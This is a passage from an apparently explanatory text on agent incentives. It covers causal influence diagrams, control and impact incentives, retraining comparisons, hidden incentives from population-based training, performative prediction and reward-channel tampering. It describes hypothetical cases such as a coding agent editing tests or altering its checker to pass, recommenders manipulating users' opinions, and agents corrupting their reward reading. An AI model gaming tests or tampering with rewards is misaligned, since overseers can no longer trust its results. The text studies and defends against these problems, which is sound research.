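The update formula can credit an effect only if it influences the reward, and in a system with users, files and graders it may do so by several routes. A *causal influence diagram* maps these routes as nodes joined by arrows. A decision node represents the agent's choice, and a utility node represents a quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. Every other node represents something in the world that could matter, such as the contents of a file. An arrow from A to B usually means A directly affects B, but if B is a decision node, it means the agent can observe A before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

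In a diagram of the coding agent, the decision is a whole attempt at a folder. Arrows lead from the decision to the program, the test file and the leftover scripts. Arrows also lead from the program and the test file to the test results, and from the test results to the reward. No arrow leads from the scripts to the reward.

### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an optimal agent has reason to influence. It proves that a single-decision diagram admits a *control incentive* on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. (The full term is "instrumental control incentive", because influence over X is a means of getting utility.) The coding agent's diagram has such a path through the test file but none through the scripts.

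The underlying definition uses a hypothetical. Take an optimal policy and leave its decision in place, but give X the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d. Then let everything that depends on X adjust. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes

E[U<sub>X(d)</sub> | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the utility, U<sub>X(d)</sub> is the utility in the hypothetical case, o is what the agent observes before deciding, and E is the average over chance. Suppose the coding agent can pass the last test only by editing it. If we keep its repaired program but restore the test file to what it would have been without the edit, the test fails and the reward falls from 1 to 0. Restoring the scripts in the same way does not change the reward.

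The proof of the path criterion is short. If there is no path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the hypothetical doesn't change the utility. If there is a path, one can always construct a model with the same arrows in which each variable along the path copies the previous one, and this model has the incentive. So a missing path rules out a control incentive in every model that fits the diagram, but a path shows only that some model with those arrows has one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't compare the strength of different incentives, and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram. In training, the developer's design choices often determine these relationships.

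An agent can have a control incentive on X and still do best by leaving X alone. Suppose the coding agent can repair the program so well that every test passes without being edited. Corrupting the test file would still lose the agent its reward, so under the definition it has a control incentive on the file. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes control incentives in terms of whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from gaining control over a variable. It contrasts them with intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, and proves that the same path criterion applies to both. For training to select for editing the test, attempts with the edit must also earn more on average than attempts without it, and the arrows don't show whether they do.

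### Real clicks and predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. If the utility is the number of real clicks, the posts affect it directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect it through the user's opinions, because someone whose opinions have shifted will click on different things. The second route creates a control incentive on opinions. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

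The proposed redesign changes only the utility, scoring the system on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the score, so the control incentive on those opinions disappears. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks by showing posts the user would have liked with their original opinions.

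For this to work, the predictions must not include the changes in opinion. A model that learned from people who had already read a long series of recommended posts would include the effects of that reading in its predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself. In an earlier paper on the same ideas, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if an incentive on a proxy leads to the same decisions. If the posts with the highest predicted clicks are also the most inflammatory, the redesigned system will still inflame its users.

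### Impact without control

The redesigned recommender can still change opinions. Carey (2024), in a chapter of *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* written with four co-authors, describes this remaining influence using the concept of an *impact incentive*. The definition uses a baseline policy, such as showing posts that leave opinions unchanged, and a measure of distance from the baseline's result. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X further than some threshold from where the baseline would have left it. A diagram admits this incentive whenever X and a utility node are both downstream of the decision. X doesn't have to lie between the decision and the utility node, so the criterion covers everything that admits a control incentive and more. Carey's example is a recommender whose persuasive videos are the ones a user would have clicked on anyway, before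 any change in preferences.

This distinction roughly matches Sober's. Selection for an effect requires the kind of route that a control incentive describes, while impact without control is a by-product, like the path Williams's fox makes in the snow. But some by-products fall outside Carey's definition of an impact incentive, which requires every optimal policy to have the impact. Unlike the fox, which can't walk through deep snow without making a path, a coding agent can easily succeed without leaving its scripts behind, and it gets as much reward if it deletes them. Some optimal policies therefore leave an empty folder, so there is no impact incentive on the scripts relative to that baseline. Training can still produce the habit of leaving them.

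Researchers use "incentive" in different ways. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence. For example, an agent rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible may still change what a person wants, and the paper counts this as an incentive because success at the objective causes the change. Everitt and colleagues would call it a side effect. The paper attributes the narrower usage to an assumption that side effects are generally more innocuous than the results of direct influence. Biology gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since a desert ecosystem in the Negev partly depends on soil that snails excrete as a by-product.

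### Removing an incentive without rewarding preservation

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the recommender's redesign to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be one example. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate variable. The developer estimates the value the variable would have had under some default action, then computes the reward with the variable fixed at that value.

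In the toy example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still blocking the short way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

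Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When this happened, the agent took the short way, and its average reward rose to 1.43. The objective removed the incentive to move the person but did not reward keeping them in place.

The alternative is an impact measure, which penalizes the agent when a variable moves away from its baseline. Carey points out that the penalty creates a control incentive on the variable, because the agent gains by holding it in place. A recommender penalized for changes in opinion would have an incentive to counteract shifts that political content creators had caused, while one with a path-specific objective would let opinions drift. Carey thinks the path-specific objective suits cases where the concern is manipulation, and the impact measure suits cases where designers know what value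 a variable should have and want to protect it.

A path-specific objective depends on events that didn't happen, and beyond a single time step experiments can't in general establish what would have happened, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions. The variable also has to tolerate undirected influence, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet.

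### From "Discovering Agents" to an experiment

The choice of what counts as the agent can also change a diagram's verdict. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the reward each action will lead to and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole learner and its utility is the actual reward, the next state of the environment lies on the path from action to reward, so there is a control incentive on it. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, which depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same machine, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward in the second case.

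*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. To apply this definition, one can change how the next state affects the reward, retrain the Q-learner and see whether it acts differently. Carey cautions that such approaches still depend on which variables the analyst treats as causal mechanisms and which as ordinary physical variables.

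A language model adapts largely during training. If a developer changes the checking program after training, the weights stay the same, although further training might change them. The finished model may still change its behaviour when it reads that the checking program will restore the original tests. This change shows what the model has learned to respond to, but not which effects training selected for.

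A *retraining comparison* applies the definition to a single effect. The developer trains twice from the same starting weights, once with the link from the effect to reward and once without it, to see whether the effect still develops. Suppose the coding agent edits tests in 2% of its attempts before training. After training, it does so in 40% of attempts in the run that counts edited tests and 5% in the run that doesn't. Editing rose by 38 percentage points in the first run, and 35 of those points depend on the link. The other 3 need a different explanation, such as a general tendency to change more files.

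The developer has to cut the link while leaving the effect possible. Here, the checking program can restore the original test file after the attempt has ended. Making the file read-only would also stop the edits, but it wouldn't show what training favours, because the agent could no longer make them.

The comparison also needs equal exploration, meaning that both runs sample the behaviour about equally often at the start. If the edit never occurs in either run, the result gives no evidence about the link. If it occurs in only one run, the difference may be due to luck. Starting both runs from a model that already edits tests in a few percent of attempts helps with both problems.

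Even with the link in place, neutral habits can become more or less common by chance, so one run of each kind isn't enough. The developer should repeat both kinds with several seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) and check whether the difference between them is large compared with the variation among seeds. Repeating the runs may be the most expensive requirement for a large model.

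Finally, the effect has to be measurable in both runs. Edited test files are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure how far a model has shifted its users' beliefs, especially in the run where the reward no longer depends on those beliefs and the developer has less reason to record them.

Farquhar and colleagues ran something close to a retraining comparison on a simulated recommender, with 100 seeds. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. A population of small neural networks learns to recommend articles, and every ten steps an outer loop replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. In the altered runs, the researchers cut the link in this outer loop by choosing which networks to copy using scores computed as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values or had followed a baseline.

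Without the link, preferences drifted less and the recommendations were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. In this simulation, then, selection strengthened part of the change in preferences, and the rest was a by-product. The size of the by-product depends on an assumption built into the simulation, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a real recommender changes its users.

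The experiment also included an older method that weakens the link by moving the networks between groups of users. It slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. Accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which changes preferences whether or not there is an incentive to change them. A retraining comparison should therefore check whether cutting the link also changed how well the model does its task.

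### The coding agent's effects

The table applies both methods to the coding agent, with the checking program computing the reward. It also adds one new effect: an agent that runs the full set of tests after every small change may find faults more reliably, but it slows down a server that other attempts share.

| Effect | Route to the reward | Classification | Change for the comparison run | Expected result |
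|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired code | Program → test results → reward | Control incentive, selected for | Run the tests on the original program | Repairs stop improving, and edits to the tests may increase |
| Edited test | Test file → test results → reward, if the checking program runs the agent's copy | Control incentive, selected for if the edit raises the average reward | Restore the original test file before grading | Editing grows only if it has some other cause |
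| Stray files | None | By-product that success doesn't require | Delete the files before grading, in case there is an overlooked route | No difference |
| Slower shared server | None, if grading has no time limit | By-product of running many tests | Grade each attempt on a separate machine, for the same reason | No difference |

The predictions are more useful than the labels because they can turn out to be wrong. If retraining with the stray files deleted before grading removed the habit of leaving them, the diagram would be missing an arrow from the files to the grade. For example, the checking program might have been running one of the scripts as a test.

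### What would pay and what training learns

A causal diagram shows which effects would increase the utility of an agent capable enough to exploit them. Carey and colleagues note that their analysis assumes the agent is sufficiently capable of attaining utility, but doesn't depend on how it works inside. Training doesn't guarantee that capability. An incentive may stay hidden from one algorithm until another reveals it, a trained model may or may not pursue it, and algorithms can learn different things from the same feedback.

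In the shared server example, a causal diagram can show an incentive that the training algorithm doesn't reinforce. Suppose the developer adds a time limit, so that attempts on a slow server sometimes fail. A path now runs from the agent's decision through the server's speed to its reward, and an optimal agent would avoid running unnecessary tests. But if one attempt slows every attempt in its group equally, subtracting the group mean in GRPO cancels the lost reward, so training doesn't discourage the slowdown. A retraining comparison that used GRPO could find no difference between runs with and without the time limit, even though the diagram is correct.

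A retraining comparison can also miss incentives that depend on several decisions. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens only if both of its dials are set to 9. If the first dial is at 8, the second makes no difference, so there is no control incentive on it. An optimal policy sets the first dial correctly, but a policy early in training may almost never do so. Similarly, a coding agent might be able to raise its reward by finding the checking program and then altering it. If the agent never looks for the program, a retraining comparison will show no difference, however much the alteration would have raised the reward.

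## Experiments on changes to the environment, within an episode and beyond it

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The first 40% of each episode was a preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move and nobody got any reward. Agents could drag the boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so.

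Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, report that after about 25 million episodes the hiders began to build shelters, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box they didn't need.

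The hiders build mostly during the preparation phase, so the credit for moving a box has to come from rewards later in the same episode. Very little of it comes directly, because with the paper's settings a reward that arrives 96 steps after an action is weighted by about 0.006 in that action's credit. Most of the credit comes through the critic, the network that predicts reward in PPO, the training algorithm. The critic here sees the full state of the game. Once it has learned that a locked box in a doorway tends to precede more reward, locking the box raises the critic's prediction, and PPO credits the action with that rise. When the critic had only the agents' own limited view, training never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

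Credit stops at the end of the episode, where the algorithm sets predicted future reward to zero. All hiders on a team get the same reward, including any that build nothing. The baseline here is the critic's prediction, so this shared benefit doesn't cancel, as it would if the baseline were the teammates' average reward.

Baker and colleagues also changed where a shelter would increase reward and trained again, which comes close to a retraining comparison. They put food in the middle of the area and gave the hiders extra reward for eating it while hidden. The hiders built a shelter around the food. In a harder variant, eaten food reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth or a sixth as long as those of the whole area, the hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a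 small shelter for themselves.

The place and size of the shelters therefore depend on what earns reward, as we would expect if training selected for the shelters' effects. In another game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from food. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

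### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A language model can process only a limited amount of text, called its context, at once. When a long task exceeds this limit, the agent loses access to any earlier work it hasn't saved. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave agents a folder that lasts for one episode and trained them on shopping, software repair, online research and the development of machine-learning models. The reward depended only on the task. Each time the system replaced the context, the agent had to write a short file for its own later use, but other notes were voluntary.

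Training raised the average success rate of a small model from 17.4% to 54.4%. The share of episodes in which the agent voluntarily stored information, retrieved it and used it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last.

To test whether the notes helped, Luo and colleagues blanked the trained agent's saved files when its context was first replaced. Success fell by 14.1 percentage points. Replacing the contents with notes from the wrong task lowered it by 11.5 points. They also trained a version in which they excluded every response that handled memory files from the updates. The files could still help this agent, but it got no credit for writing or reading them, and its success rate reached only 21.1%.

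Unlike a retraining comparison, leaving commands that save notes out of the updates removes the credit for saving a note but keeps the note's effect on the reward. It is also less precise, because one command can both repair a program and save a note, so the experiment may also remove credit for ordinary work. Even so, the two experiments support each other. The notes affect success, and most of the improvement disappears when training can't reinforce the responses that produce them.

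A rival method illustrates the need for variation. It gave the same model six special memory tools in place of ordinary file commands. During training, the model tried these tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed the full sequence of storing, retrieving and using a piece of information. The untrained model assigned higher probabilities to file commands than to the special tools, so training had many more examples of file use to reinforce.

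The notes in this study disappear at the end of the episode. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a model whose notes last longer. The model reads a long record in stretches and writes what matters into a memory bank. For each stretch, eight attempts start from identical copies of the bank and are scored on questions about what they stored. All eight attempts at the next stretch then start from the bank with the highest score.

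The model's writing thus changes the prompts it trains on later. But if the update compares the eight attempts with their average, as GRPO does, a good inherited bank helps all eight equally and the benefit cancels. A note earns no credit for being useful in a later stretch unless the earlier questions already tested for that use. Choosing the best bank selects an environment for the next attempts, but it doesn't select among weights, because all eight attempts come from the same ones. In biologists' terms, the influence on later prompts is niche construction, and the training procedure as described gives no reason to think the model adapts to produce it.

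### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Developers often intend an algorithm to ignore the later consequences of its actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether some learners exploit those consequences anyway. A learner causes *auto-induced distributional shift* when its own behaviour changes the data it receives. A recommender might do this by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake and prevents the predicted crash.

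Krueger and colleagues distinguish several things that people often conflate when they talk about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive users away if the remaining users are easier to predict. An algorithm that ignores who comes back may hide this incentive, while another may reveal it. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

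Experiments show only what a learner pursues. If a learner doesn't exploit a shift, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the learner may have lacked capacity, data or luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, and a learner fails one if it exploits the shift.

In the first test, the learner receives no input and guesses two target numbers at every step, with squared error as the loss. The second target comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first target also has mean 0, but its variance is 0 if the learner's previous guess for the second target was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, but its formulas and plots use this version.)

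At any single step, the best guess for both targets is 0. Guessing slightly more than 0.5 for the second target increases the expected error now but makes the first target perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because the gradient for each guess depends only on that guess and its own target, not on how the guess affects the next target. This resembles training to imitate fixed data, except that here the guesses affect later data.

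Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Because the targets are random, each learner's guesses drift slightly and can sometimes exceed 0.5. When a learner's guess has just exceeded 0.5, its error on the next first target is smaller, so it is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although neither the loss nor the rule for updating each learner had changed.

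### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice at the previous step.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The developer wants a *myopic* agent, which considers only the current reward and so should defect.

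The basic learner uses Williams's REINFORCE rule and credits each action only with the reward from the same step. In the formula for two options, R₁ − R₀ is −1/2 for cooperating, so cooperation should disappear, and it almost always did. With population-based training, the agents often cooperated, and did so more with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

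Cooperation also survived with an interval of one step, when copying follows every step and depends on that step's reward alone, so its survival does not depend only on the outer loop judging learners over a longer time than the updates do. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five agents, all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2 and becomes the one to be replaced. If we follow the reward table one step further, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

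The comparison therefore favours cooperators even though it covers only one step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated before and is benefiting from having done so. Such an agent meets the condition of differential benefit in the same way as a beaver family that lives behind the dam it built.

Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval, without copying any agents. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so assigning credit over a longer interval can produce cooperation without copying.

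The second experiment had no outer loop and used Q-learning that ignored all future reward. The agent acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the action with the higher estimated reward. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the agent's estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets two of the rewards in the table, 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −1/2 for defecting after defecting. Its estimates can then stay close together while it cooperates most of the time.

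In the 2020 version of the paper, the plot of Q-learning in the main text shows five runs, and in three of them the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A larger plot in the appendix, which includes these five, shows this failure in 10 of 30 runs. The failure persisted when the researchers ran the test for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

All these runs started with the previous action set to cooperation and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that an algorithm that ignores future reward can still learn to act in ways that increase it, but it is poor evidence about how often that happens.

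### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner can still change its environment, but another learner receives the benefit. This makes context swapping a kind of retraining comparison, because it removes the link between the effect and the learner's own reward.

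In both tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the basic learners. With Q-learning, no agent cooperated most of the time. The main shortfall was in a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users of each type become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the article in the top position. The recommender learns to predict which article a user will click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, each with 20 recommenders. Population-based training copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

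With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Some of this could be because better recommenders change users more, so the researchers also compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. At low accuracy, the outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. The researchers took this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the shift.

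This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide. Prediction becomes easier when only one type of user remains, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. Comparing runs at equal accuracy therefore doesn't fully separate accuracy from the shift. The pattern also held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The shift was part of the simulation, so the experiment can't show how much real recommenders change their users.

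Context swapping did not work in the recommender. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder, and when the outer loop was present, swapping had no apparent effect on how fast or how far the users changed. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the environment diverge, so a recommender suited to one group of users is moved to a group whose interests have become different. Farquhar and colleagues also tried moving recommenders between groups, in the simulation described earlier, and found more drift. Context swapping therefore seems to need environments that stay similar enough for the same behaviour to work in all of them.

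### What counts as an episode

In these experiments, the stretch of behaviour that researchers called an episode was not always the stretch that training could influence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, calls the first the *intuitive episode*, meaning any natural-seeming unit at the end of which a developer gives reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. He calls the second the *incentivized episode*, meaning the span of consequences to which the training updates are actually causally sensitive. A training run that lasts from January to July can't punish a model for ignoring consequences more than six months ahead, but the incentivized episode may be much shorter than that.

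According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an episode for a language model ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token, so the model's own behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. But consequences that come after the response can still affect an update if another part of the training procedure passes credit across that boundary.

Carlsmith's example is an agent that can take a reward of 1 today or give a reward of 10 to tomorrow's agent. As Carlsmith understands it, if a developer treats each day as an episode, a basic policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE favours taking the 1. He cites Krueger and colleagues as evidence that some other methods don't favour this, and reprints five of their Q-learning runs, in two of which the agent learned to cooperate. These five are a different selection from those in the main text of Krueger and colleagues'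 paper. Carlsmith recommends examining the training procedure closely and running experiments, because the details can be counterintuitive.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the computation for one token also feeds into the predictions of later ones. As Carlsmith understands it, training on text prediction therefore favours computation that helps with later tokens. So treating the prediction of each token as a separate episode can mislead, because it suggests that training never rewards preparation for later tokens.

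Developers sometimes assign credit across episodes deliberately. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has a language model attempt the same task over several episodes. The environment resets each time, but the model keeps the full transcript, so what it finds out in an early attempt can help in a later one. If training credits early actions with the later successes they make possible, the incentivized episode is the whole series. Krueger and colleagues, by contrast, tested for incentives the developer didn't intend to reveal.

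A reader's comment under Carlsmith's post suggests defining an episode as roughly the region of time and space that encloses everything on any path from an action to the reward. For the coding agent, this region would include the edited test and, if someone reused the folder, perhaps part of the next attempt.

This usefully replaces the episode's end date with a set of causal routes, much like the path criterion for control incentives. But the reward at the end of a path has to be one the algorithm credits to the action that starts it. In the game against one's past self, REINFORCE without an outer loop doesn't credit cooperation with the next step's reward, although cooperating always increases that reward. The individual paths are also more informative than the region enclosing them, because the region can include by-products. For example, the coding agent's leftover scripts appear during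 the episode and in the same folder as the test file, but they aren't on any causal path from an action to reward.

Carlsmith also warns that training within a ten-minute episode might still produce a goal that extends well beyond those ten minutes. Only consequences within the incentivized episode can directly shape the updates, but the resulting model may come to pursue later ones.

### Retraining on data the model has caused

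Credit for an action's effects may stop at the end of an episode while data continue to pass from one round of training to the next. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The rate makes default more likely, and the bank later retrains its model on the result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses such cases, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about.

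Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's loss on one example Z. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it causes:

θ<sub>PO</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z ~ D(θ)</sub> ℓ(Z; θ)

It is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit those data better:

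θ<sub>PS</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z ~ D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> ℓ(Z; θ)

In the first definition, the data change with the candidate θ, while in the second they stay fixed during the search for the best fit. Retraining also keeps the data fixed within each round, fitting a new model to the data that the last model caused. So if retraining converges, it converges to a stable point, where another round would return the same model.

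A version of the paper's coin example shows the difference. A model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for some event, and its prediction raises the true probability to 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable value of θ is about 0.222, where the prediction equals the true probability, but the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25. There the model predicts 0.75 while the true probability is 0.725. The prediction is slightly too high, but it makes the event easier to predict by pushing its probability further from 0.5.

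Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data can respond, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β measures its smoothness. They also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is curved and neither the loss nor the data can change abruptly. In the coin example, the two points differ by less than 0.03.

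Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Each retraining fits the model to the last outcome, which causes the opposite outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The prediction test from Krueger and colleagues also has a jump at 0.5, but retraining immediately settles on a guess of 0 for each target. Both targets have mean 0 whatever the learner guessed before, so this is the best fit and the only stable point. The expected squared errors are then σ² for the first target and 1 for the second, or σ² + 1 in total. If the learner instead keeps guessing just above 0.5 for the second target, the expected error on that target rises to about 1.25 and the error on the first falls to zero.

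Causing the shift therefore gives a lower total error once σ² exceeds about 0.25. When σ² is 1, the stable guesses have a total error of 2, while the guesses that cause the shift have about 1.25. The gap grows without limit as σ² increases. The theorem that keeps the two kinds of point close doesn't apply, because a tiny change in the guess can remove all the variance.

Retraining on data that a model has influenced therefore doesn't, by itself, select for influence that makes the data easier to predict, though the influence does change what the next model learns. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions of the convergence results to several learners, and to models trained partly on data that earlier models generated, as long as the amount of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for language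 models.

### Developers as an outer loop

The conclusion changes if a developer compares several models by their results after use. If σ² = 1, a developer who tries both predictors from the test will measure errors of 2 and 1.25, and will probably keep the one that manipulates its target, even though neither retraining nor gradient descent would have favoured it.

Developers make such comparisons all the time when they try different training settings, keep the best-scoring version of a model, abandon runs that go wrong and decide which model to release. A causal diagram of the whole process therefore has to continue beyond the reward. Behaviour during training affects the reward, which affects the weights. The weights affect the scores, costs and impressions that developers use to choose a model, and that choice determines which model goes on to influence the world.

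These later steps can favour something different from what the reward favours. Editing a test may raise the coding agent's reward, so that the updates reinforce the editing. The outer loop then selects against this behaviour if the developer reads some of the attempts and discards any model that edits tests, but it may select for it again if the developer looks only at the final scores. If two models behave identically in everything the developer checks, the choice between them can't depend on how they would differ after release.

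Carlsmith expects that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. One reason is that picking one of eight models conveys at most three bits of information, while a training run may compute its updates from many thousands of rewarded episodes. A developer who chooses among a few candidates every few months also resembles population-based training with a small population and a long interval, settings that produced less cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. But a developer can also investigate why one model did better and redesign the next run, while population-based training only copies and adjusts.

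Choosing a model has a more lasting effect if the next model starts from its weights or learns from its outputs. The choice can also depend on consequences over a much longer period than any episode. If a company decides whether to keep a model based on several months of revenue and complaints, the model's effects on its users over those months can influence the decision, even if no training update ever used them.

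## Experiments on effects upon the reward channel

The *reward channel* is everything between what happened and the number the learner receives, such as sensors, test code, graders and stored scores. *Tampering* means changing this channel so that the number rises without the agent doing the task any better. Most simulated environments rule out tampering because they keep the reward in a part of the program that no action can reach. In the hide-and-seek experiments, for example, the agents could move boxes and ramps but could not change the score directly.

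*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the learner reads its reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis. At each step, a program computes the true reward and moves one block, the offset block, to represent it. If the agent knocks the offset block, it corrupts only one reading, because the program moves that block again at the next step. If the agent pushes the other block, the base block, all later readings are wrong, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. The researchers keep a separate record of the true reward and use that record only to judge how well the agent did.

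### Taking one action and rating another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to change which action gets credit for a moved block. Their agents learn from *approval*, a rating of how good an action is in the current situation, including its later consequences. Because the rating already covers those consequences, the update credits each action only with its own rating. In ordinary approval learning, the agent takes an action and receives a rating of that same action. If the action pushes a block, the push can raise the rating that action is credited with.

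Decoupled approval works as follows at each step:

1. The agent observes the situation s.
2. The algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy, an action a to take and a query k to rate.
3. The agent carries out a, which may move the blocks.
4. The approver rates k, and the agent reads the rating from the blocks, including any error that a has caused.
5. The update makes k more or less probable according to that reading. It gives a no credit.

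The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating of the query and c the amount that the taken action adds to the reading. Leaving out the learning rate, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∂ log π(k | s) / ∂w] = E[δ(s, k) × ∂ log π(k | s) / ∂w] + E[c] × E[∂ log π(k | s) / ∂w]

The second term splits into a product because c depends on a, which the algorithm drew independently of k. The last factor of that product is the slope of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the factor is zero. The remaining term is the update the agent would have received from accurate ratings. The corruption drops out for the same reason the baseline does in Williams's rule.

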